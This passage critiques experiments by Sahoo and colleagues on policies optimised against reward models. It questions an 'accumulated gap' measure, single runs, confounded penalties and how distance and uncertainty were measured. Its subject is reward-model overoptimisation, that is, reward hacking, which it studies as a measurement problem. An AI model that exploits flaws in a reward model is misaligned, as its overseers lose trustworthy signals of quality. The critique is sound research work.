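However, the accumulated gap is a doubtful measure. In the run with β = 0.31, the gap fell as low as −3 million. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so a number this large almost certainly means that the starting accuracy was zero. The formula adds a constant of about 0.00000012 to avoid dividing by zero, and an accuracy of 36% divided by that constant is 3 million. Negative gaps don't count towards the total, so any step with a few correct answers would have added nothing to it. The least conservative policy may therefore look safest because of one bad starting measurement. The paper gives no accuracy figures, so we can't tell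 whether true quality fell in any of the runs.

Sahoo and colleagues also ran each setting only once, and three results fall into increasing order by chance one time in six. The penalty in the second phase grew with β too, so the runs differed in two ways. They attribute the result to a higher β making responses less varied, but the measured variety was almost identical in all three cases. The proof in the appendix, which is meant to support this claim, shows variety increasing with β.

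The contrast between distance and uncertainty may partly reflect how they were measured. Sahoo and colleagues measured distance before the second phase but list uncertainty among the results of that phase, by which time the responses may have moved. They also measured distance to the average of the training examples' features. If half the examples were poems and half were computer code, a text near the average could be unlike any of them.

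Even if the result holds up, it concerns how close a policy is to its reference. The second phase did not test the uncertainty rules, because it maximised the average score with no penalty for disagreement. The reward models did disagree most in the run with the largest accumulated gap, which is the pattern required for an uncertainty penalty to work. A more useful experiment would keep the second phase the same for every policy, repeat each run several times, and check whether the reward models disagreed about the particular responses they overrated.
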